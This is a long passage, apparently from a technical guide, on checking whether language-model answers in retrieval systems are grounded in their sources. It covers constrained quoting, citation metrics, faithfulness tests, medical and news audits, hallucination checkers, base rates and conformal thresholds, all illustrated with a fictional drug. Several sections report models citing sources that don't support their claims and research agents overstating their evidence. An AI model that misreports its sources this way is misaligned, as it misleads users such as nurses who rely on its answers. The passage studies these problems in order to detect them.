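Enforcing verbatim copying requires a different kind of rule, because no fixed context-free grammar can require an output to repeat an arbitrary input. GopherCite used such a rule for its quotations. Štulc and Drchal have the model copy an entire passage and put tags around the relevant parts. At each step, the decoder allows only tokens that continue the passage or form a valid tag. Because the decoder tracks the position in the passage, it can identify which occurrence of a repeated phrase the model has marked.

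With the constraint, 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%) failed to reproduce the text, because the model didn't finish its reasoning or its answer. Without it, the same prompts produced altered text in 34.6% of outputs on average. But models often marked the wrong part. On questions about legal passages, the marked text averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the reference answers. On four of the six datasets, models were more accurate when they listed the relevant parts with some surrounding words instead of marking them, even though the software couldn't locate 8.5% of the listed parts on average.

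### Valid form, wrong dose

Each of these constraints still allows a wrong answer for the patient with kidney disease.

| Constraint | What it rules out | A valid but wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format with a number for the dose | A missing or misspelled field | `{"drug": "fictamol", "dose_mg": 40}` |
| List of drug names | A drug that isn't in the handbook | "fictazine" |
| Knowledge graph | A link that isn't in the graph | fictamol, usual maximum dose, 40 mg |
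| Database columns | A query for a column that doesn't exist | A query for the usual maximum |
| Verbatim copying | A changed quotation | "the maximum dose is 40 mg a day" |

A rule can also force the model to answer when it should abstain. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, an early model, for the year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it wrote "about 1895". They then allowed only years beginning with 19, which left it no way to abstain, and it answered 1952. The rule made the answer look plausible, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

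Suppose the search misses the fictamol entry, and the model gives "not stated" a probability of 90%, "40" 6% and "20" 4%. If the dose field allows only the two numbers, masking raises "40" to 60% and "20" to 40%. The receiving software then gets what looks like an ordinary dose, with no sign that the model would probably have answered "not stated". If the field also allows "not stated", that answer keeps its 90% probability.

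The prompt should tell the model that it can abstain and give the exact wording for doing so. Otherwise the model might begin with "The handbook doesn't say", and the mask would block the first word. That would remove most of the probability of abstaining, and the decoder could still pick a dose. Štulc and Drchal's format avoids this problem because a model can copy the passage without marking anything. This matters in their legal test, where half of the questions have no answer in the passage.

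## Citing sources for each statement

Suppose the hospital's assistant replies that the maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day and adds "handbook, page 212". A nurse can check the dose by reading one page instead of searching the whole book. But the page may not exist, or it may not mention the dose. It may also give the right dose even though the model took the number from its training rather than the page. Each of these problems needs a different test.

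### Ways to add citations

A developer can label the retrieved passages in the prompt and tell the model to follow each sentence with the labels of the passages that support it, or can add citations after the model has finished its answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues compared the two methods in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), using a test called ALCE.

In one setup, ChatGPT received five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the answers contained similar shares of the expected facts (40.4% and 38.3%), but the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the sentences in the first setup and only 26.7% in the second. Generating four answers in the first setup and keeping the one with the best support raised the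 share of fully supported sentences to 84.8%.

The gap is probably due more to answering from memory than to adding citations after the answer is written. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an add-on for Granite, an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model, that inserts citations into finished answers. When it replaced the citations that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had written on the ALCE benchmark, the share of supported sentences fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, but the share of relevant citations rose from 58.1% to 65.9%.

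Code can guarantee that a cited source exists. When the model starts a citation, a constrained decoder can allow only the labels of passages that the system retrieved. Software then fills in the title, page number and link from its own records, so the model can't invent them. Without constrained decoding, software can still compare each citation with the search record and delete any that don't match.

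*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared commercial assistants' citations with their search logs and found that 7% of the citations by GPT-4o models were missing from the logs. The logs may have been incomplete, or the models may have cited pages they remembered from training. Some of Gemini's numbered citations led to no source. Invented citations now seem to be rare. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts them at 1–2%. But a model can still cite a real source that doesn't support its statement, such as storage instructions for a statement about a dose, and limiting it to a list of permitted labels doesn't prevent this.

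### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, called attribution to identified sources. The system must provide a statement $s$ together with some parts $P$ of a corpus. The statement is attributable to $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$".

A statement can be attributable to a source even if the reader has to do some reasoning. In one example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album was released is attributable because a reader can work out his age from the two dates.

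The test applies to what a sentence means in context. If a nurse asks about fictamol in kidney disease and the assistant replies "20 mg a day", the statement to check is "The maximum dose of fictamol for patients with kidney disease is 20 mg a day". The definition also specifies a time, because the meaning of a phrase like "this year's limit" depends on the date.

Attribution, like groundedness, doesn't require the source to be true. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source should also be adequate for the user's situation, for example by covering the right group of patients.

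### Citation recall and precision

ALCE scores citations on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together, with uncited sentences counted as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other cited passages support it without that one. If a sentence lacks full support, all its citations score zero for precision.

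Suppose the assistant has three passages:

- A: "The maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day."
- B: "In kidney disease, the maximum dose of fictamol is 20 mg a day."
- C: "Store fictamol below 25 °C."

| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Fully supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day. | A, C | Yes | A |
| Kidney disease halves the maximum dose. | A, B | Yes | A, B |
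| Fictamol may cause drowsiness. | C | No | None |

In the first sentence, C is irrelevant because A is enough without it. The second sentence needs both passages, since neither alone shows that the dose is halved. The scores are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{2}{3}\approx67\%\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{3}{5}=60\%$$

The precision rule can unfairly penalize a citation that supports only half of a sentence, because it counts as irrelevant if another citation supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues also point out that a system can get nearly perfect scores by copying the top passage and citing it, so they measure fluency and correctness as well. Neither citation score penalizes omissions, so an answer that gives a kidney patient only the first sentence, citing A, scores 100% on both.

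ALCE uses a model to check whether passages support a sentence. The model's results matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can be correct even if the model didn't rely on the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds a passage that agrees. GopherCite could have had the same problem because it chose a quotation after writing the answer.

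This matters when the handbook changes, though it may not matter to a nurse who only wants to confirm today's dose. If the hospital lowers the limit from 40 mg to 30 mg, a model that relied on its training may keep answering 40 mg, and tests with the old handbook would not have revealed the problem.

One way to test whether an answer relies on a cited passage is to remove the passage and have the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, the passage probably wasn't necessary. But the new answer may use different words, which makes the two hard to compare. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by keeping the original sentence and recalculating the probability that the model would write it without the passage.

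Their software removes random sets of sentences from the context. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the resulting probability of the original statement. The software then fits

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much sentence $i$ contributed to the statement. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

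Suppose the model gives "40 mg a day" a probability of 0.90 with passage A and 0.88 without it. On the scale in the formula, these are 2.2 and 2.0, so A has a weight of about 0.2. Without passage B, the probability of "20 mg in kidney disease" falls from 0.90 to 0.10, or from 2.2 to −2.2 on the same scale, so B has a weight of 4.4. Both citations are correct, but the model relied heavily on B and hardly at all on A.

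ContextCite can also identify a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting passages would miss. With 32 removals, it matched or beat the alternatives, including methods based on attention weights, on two small open-weight models. However, it needs the model's token probabilities and dozens of extra runs. A simple sum of weights can also understate the importance of two passages that contain the same fact, since either one is enough.

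Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by adding text instead of removing it. They had Command R+, a model trained for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to another document and asked the question again. If the model then cited the altered document, this suggested that it was matching words instead of using the document's content.

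When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, but the paper's abstract describes it as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". A relevant document with the answer added at the end may also look like real support. The experiment shows that the model can easily be led to cite an altered document, but it doesn't measure how often the model answers from memory or what share of its ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

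### Audits of medical and news answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Its software, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support them. The study covered about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers had at least one unsupported statement. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), GPT-4's judgments agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

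The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used human judges in a BBC-led study of news answers. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

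The EBU (2025) reported significant issues in 45% of the answers from four AI assistants. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. In the report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

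The broadcasters aren't neutral, since assistants compete with them for readers, but their figures also show improvement. According to ASIS International, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37% in the later study. There seems to have been no newer round by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 results.

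### Errors in long conversations and reports

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests citations over several turns of conversation. It started with 950 questions about law, research, medical guidelines and coding, and a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every subject except coding, the judging software looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could.

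The table shows the percentage of claims that failed on the research questions. A reference failure means the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong, and a content failure means the source doesn't support the claim.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
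| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the bad references but left many claims without support. Fan and colleagues note that models often couldn't open the PDF files that contain research papers. This may explain some of these failures.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A model's earlier answers are part of its context, so later answers can draw on a false citation. Error rates rose in later turns on tasks that required citations, but fell in coding, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. A hospital could limit this problem by running a new search for each question and removing from the conversation history any citations that failed a check.

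Models newer than those in HalluHard still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the main conclusions of long reports. They searched all the documents each report cited for evidence both for and against each conclusion. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

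The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or higher. On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions met that threshold, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. If a report concludes that 40 mg of fictamol is safe and cites a page that supports this, checking that citation would not reveal that another page in the report's list of sources makes an exception for kidney disease.

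Singha Roy and colleagues argue that reading whole documents reduces overstatement. But GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the two systems that overstated least, and it opened only 19% of the pages it cited, although search results may have shown it extracts from the rest. Differences in reading therefore can't explain the whole ranking.

### Whether readers check

Citations make statements much easier to check for readers who want to do so. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described checking an assistant's references before relying on its answer. Citations also help auditors, who can test thousands of statements against the cited pages even if ordinary users never open them.

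Most users seem to open few of the references an assistant cites. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Engagement was highest with ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with less accurate references. The study was small, and the students had less reason to check references than a clinician responsible for a patient would.

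Surveys give higher figures, but these depend on respondents' memory and on whom the researchers count. The Social Science Research Council reports that among people who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked the links and 28% said they rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

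In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the share among all respondents, which is 4%. The two figures are consistent because only about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week.

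Citations can affect readers' trust even when readers don't open them. Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT's citations would make its answers look too authoritative, and later experiments support this concern. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), also found that links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented.

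If a nurse opened 12% of the citations at random, about seven in eight unsupported statements would go unchecked. The hospital could make checking easier by displaying the cited handbook text beside each dose. It could also have software check every citation before the nurse sees the answer.

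## Checking an answer against its sources

Since readers open few citations, the hospital can have software compare each answer with the handbook before a nurse sees it. This software, called the checker, checks only groundedness, so it can't catch a mistake in the handbook itself. It can also pass an unsupported claim or flag a supported one.

### From claims to a verdict

RT4CHART, the method from Yu and colleagues, goes through the usual steps one at a time. First, a language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense by themselves. The claims must keep any negations, quantities and conditions. If the model drops "in kidney disease" from "in kidney disease, the maximum is 20 mg", the checker will test a different claim from the one the nurse reads. The model doesn't see the retrieved text at this stage, so the text can't influence how it words the claims.

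The software then divides the retrieved text into overlapping chunks, normally 25 sentences long, and a judge model compares every claim with every chunk. A claim counts as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it. Otherwise, it counts as entailed if any chunk supports it. Finally, the judge reads the whole text and confirms or changes each label.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences about a subscription:

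1. Only the free-trial plan can get a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The table shows the labels for an answer with five claims, using chunks of two sentences.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
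| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

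The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4. No single chunk contains all three, so only the final reading shows that the claim is supported. The whole answer fails because some of its claims fail.

Other checkers combine the results differently. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a set of small models that compare a claim $c$ with each document $D_j$ separately and keep the best result:

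$$\text{support}(c)=\max_j M(D_j,c)$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the search returns this year's fictamol entry and last year's, which has the wrong limit of 60 mg. Under this rule, "60 mg" passes because one document supports it. Under RT4CHART's rule for chunks, "60 mg" and "40 mg" both count as contradicted, which exposes the conflict but also blocks the right answer.

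Checking an answer claim by claim takes a lot of computation. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Splitting the answer into claims doesn't clearly make the verdict more accurate either. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting sentences into smaller claims changed GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and the best small model's from 74.7% to 73.3%.

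Splitting an answer seems to help mainly with locating the error. Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with a single prompt that asked the same judge model to mark unsupported text. The two were fairly close at identifying bad answers, but the words RT4CHART marked scored about five times higher on a measure of overlap with human annotations. A hospital that only wants to block bad answers may therefore not need to split them, but one that wants to correct them probably does.

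### Ways to compare a claim with a text

The simplest check is to search the source for the same characters as in the answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that extracts values from documents such as insurance claims. The system searches the source for an exact match to each value, then for a near match, and then for a value close to the expected label, such as "Amount Due". It also checks whether the values are consistent with each other, for example whether the items on an invoice add up to the total.

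This kind of check doesn't use a language model, so fluent wording around an invented number doesn't affect the result. The check needs to match the label as well as the number because the fictamol entry contains both 40 mg and 20 mg. A search for "40 mg" alone would pass the wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease, but a search for the number next to "kidney disease" would not. Matching can't handle much rewording, such as "half the usual limit". Răduță and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, and the figures in their case study are illustrative, so the system's real error rate is unknown.

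A small model trained for the task can recognize rewording. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and learned partly from 14,000 examples built with the help of GPT-4. For the claim that fictamol's limit is lower in kidney disease, GPT-4 would write two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as one with the usual limit and one with the kidney limit, and turn them into a document. It would then write a second document that leaves out one of the two facts. Both documents cover the same topic in similar words, but only the first supports the claim, so the small model has to learn to look for every necessary fact.

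On ten sets of human-labelled claims, this small model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that fail, so guessing scores 50%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Developers can also ask a large model whether the source text supports the answer. This method needs no training, but its strictness depends on the model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 throughout RT4CHART, the system caught 99.2% of bad answers on one test, up from 92.0%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 78.1% to 66.3%.

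Probes don't ask the model for a verdict. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a vector, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. In the method from Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, a model called the observer reads the retrieved text, the question and the finished answer, but writes nothing. The software averages the vectors for the answer's tokens at a middle layer into one vector $h$ and calculates

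$$P(\text{unsupported})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 15,090 human-labelled answers. Because each vector contained thousands of numbers, the probe tended to memorize the training answers, so they first compressed the vectors to 512 numbers. The observer needs only text, so it can check answers from a closed model.

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) instead reads the internal states of the model that writes the answer, which requires open weights. It measures the distance between a vector for the answer and a vector for the retrieved text, and flags the answer if the distance is too large. The check added less than a millisecond, while a GPT-4o judge took about five seconds.

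### RAGTruth and its labels

Two measures are common in tests of checkers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 applies once the checker has a threshold for flagging answers. It combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, with recall, the share of bad answers that the checker flags:

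$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Many of these tests use RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six models from 2023, in which people marked the unsupported words. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several checkers on its 2,700 test answers, 34.9% of which contain unsupported text.

| Checker | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
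| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, a trained model that marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Average of LettuceDetect and the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The same small model did much better when a probe read its internal states than when the researchers asked it for a verdict. They used the same prompt for every model, though, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The comparison also favours the probes and LettuceDetect, which were trained on RAGTruth's training answers. MiniCheck was not, and it was designed to check single sentences rather than whole answers. The probes were less consistent on another test, HaluEval, where their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

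RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. When annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. A checker that found one of the missing errors would have lost points for a false alarm under the old labels.

On these relabelled answers, RT4CHART had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8%. Vectara's commercial detector had perfect precision but caught only 26.9% of the bad answers. If the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard misses as many errors, the hallucination rates reported there are too low.

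### Natural errors and long texts

Some tests use errors that researchers planted, which can be much easier to find than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on both kinds. A version of Mistral 7B trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request. On three collections of natural errors, no checker reached 0.7.

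The LatentAudit results also come from planted errors. Its AUROC was 0.942, close to the GPT-4o judge's 0.948, on a balanced set where the researchers made the bad cases by replacing the retrieved text with contradictory text. In a harder test with Llama 2 and multi-step questions, AUROC was 0.988 for contradictions but 0.821 when the text only partly supported the answer. Partial support is probably the more common problem in practice, for example when a search finds the fictamol entry but misses the kidney exception.

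Chen and colleagues built one of the three natural collections, TRIVIA+, themselves. It contains 3,224 answers based on texts of up to 94,000 characters, and about 35% of the answers have unsupported content. They chose questions where a strong model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of errors without inserting any artificially.

People found these answers hard to judge as well. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six opinions per sentence.

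The table shows F1 on TRIVIA+ by the length of the source text in characters. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

| Checker | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

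A checker that flagged every answer would have perfect recall and a precision of 35%, for an F1 of about 0.52. On long texts, two of these checkers scored about the same. The judge did better, and had the best overall F1 on TRIVIA+, at 0.694. These checkers use models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better, but 5,000 characters is only two or three pages of a handbook.

### How well the FACTS judges agree with people

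To choose judges for the FACTS Grounding test, Cheng and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with human ratings on 320 answers. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had the highest macro-F1 scores, both about 65 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognizing grounded and ungrounded answers. Both judges were much better at recognizing grounded answers (85 and 80) than ungrounded ones (46 and 50).

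The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. People had rated 252 of the answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a checker. In this comparison, a judge that passed every answer would have been right 79% of the time, while Gemini was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The most accurate judge, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 81% of the time but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

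If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never wrote an ungrounded claim would score about 78%, and the best models score 74–76%. The judges may be more reliable on answers from stronger models, but their mistakes probably account for some of the gap between the best models' scores and 100%.

### When errors are rare

About a third of the answers in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are bad. The share may be much lower in a hospital with a good model and a good search system, in which case a flagged answer is less likely to be bad. Suppose 5% of 10,000 answers are bad, and a checker catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

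| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

With the checker, 100 of the 8,650 released answers are bad, or about 1.2%, which is about a quarter of the original error rate. But only 400 of the 1,350 flagged answers, or 30%, are bad, and people who see mostly false warnings may begin to ignore them.

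In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is bad, and the checker flags a share $r$ of the bad ones and a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The same checker's precision would be 81% if 35% of answers were bad and 7% if 1% were. Its precision on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence of its precision in a hospital. If 5% of answers were bad and a checker had GPT-5's error rates from the FACTS comparison, only about 12% of the answers it flagged would be bad.

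The Grounding Probes paper contains a real case of this problem. The 14B probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all the RAGTruth test answers, but about 0.40 on those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about 10% were bad. The rarity of bad answers explains only part of the drop. For the checker in the example above, going from 35% to 10% bad answers would lower F1 from 0.81 to 0.59. The probe was also worse at ranking the answers from these two models, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82. Rathmayr and colleagues advise developers to set their own threshold if their share of bad answers differs from RAGTruth's.

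*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 32B to estimate the probability that a text supports each claim, and flags claims that fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones. The table shows the results for 6,921 claims, 1,206 of which human annotators had marked as at least partly unsupported.

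| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 catches 63 more unsupported claims but also wrongly flags 668 more supported ones. That may be worthwhile for claims about doses, if a pharmacist has time to review the extra flags, but it is hardly worthwhile for claims about visiting hours.

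Like unsupported claims, false alarms add up over a long answer. At a threshold of 0.50, the model in this study wrongly flagged 27% of supported claims. The answers averaged eight or nine claims, so most fully supported answers were very likely to have at least one claim wrongly flagged.

### Repairing a flagged answer

The hospital can withhold a flagged answer and show the nurse the handbook entry instead, or it can try to repair the answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on 916 RAGTruth answers that a first checker had flagged. Their software deleted each unsupported claim, replaced it with text from the source, or had a model rewrite it. Before accepting new text, the software looked for numbers, dates and names that were missing from the source and checked again whether the source supported the text. If the new text failed, the software deleted the claim.

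In one example, an answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentioned the possible prison sentence but not the date. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes produced a statement that was grounded but about something else. For example, it replaced a claim that a restaurant's ambiance was classy with a complaint from the source that its menu was overwhelming.

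Deletion kept 64% of the text on average and rewriting kept 80%. According to three judge models, deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content and rewriting left the most, but the models' numbers differed widely.

| Judge | Original | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 65% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 95% | 98% |

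Judging by the human labels, the judges were far too strict. Before any repair, they found unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. Some of these verdicts may be right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, but the percentages in the table don't reliably estimate how many errors remained.

The software also edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Deleting a correct claim can be harmful even if the rest of the answer is grounded. Suppose the assistant correctly replies that the maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day, or 20 mg in kidney disease, and the checker wrongly flags the second part. Deletion leaves "The maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day", which would pass a second check but is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. For doses, withholding the whole answer is safer.

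### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold so that errors stay below a target rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to the claims in a model's answers. The software scores each claim, deletes those at or below a threshold $\tau$ and returns the rest.

To find the threshold, the hospital needs $n$ calibration cases, which are questions with answers whose claims people have labelled as correct or incorrect. For each case $i$, let $r_i$ be the lowest threshold that removes every incorrect claim. This is the highest score that any incorrect claim in the answer received. For a target error rate $\alpha$, the hospital sorts these values and sets $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest, where

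$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The guarantee for a new question is then

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct})\geq 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants at most 10% of answers to contain an incorrect claim. Then $k$ is 100 × 0.9, or 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 values. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its value $r$ is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted values. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, in which case the threshold removes every incorrect claim.

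Say the 90th value is 0.85. A new answer has three claims: the usual limit of fictamol (score 0.95), the kidney limit (0.80), and an invented side effect (0.60). The software deletes the side effect and the kidney limit because both score below 0.85, even though the kidney limit was correct. The guarantee covers only the claims that remain, so it does not cover this omission.

The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but bad scores make the software delete more claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 both to write the answers and to score their claims. Their method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, while keeping most of the claims. What counts as "correct" depends on the labels. If people label claims by checking them against the handbook, the guarantee covers groundedness, and it is only as reliable as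 their labelling.

Stricter targets need more cases. With 99 cases and a 1% target, $k$ is 99, so the single worst case sets the threshold. With a 0.5% target, $k$ is 100 but there are only 99 values, so the software would have to delete everything. To promise at most one bad answer in 1,000, the hospital would need at least 999 labelled cases.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on RAG, as Feng and others had in 2025. They gave the models sufficient reference text for each question, so retrieval errors would add to the problems they found. One problem is that an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Suppose the software removes every claim from 50 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 50 contain an error. The method has met its 90% target, but one in five of the answers that nurses can read is wrong. Chen and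 colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that aren't empty and the share of these that are correct.

They found that strict targets often left empty or useless answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search in several rounds. Better scores can reduce the loss without requiring much computation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

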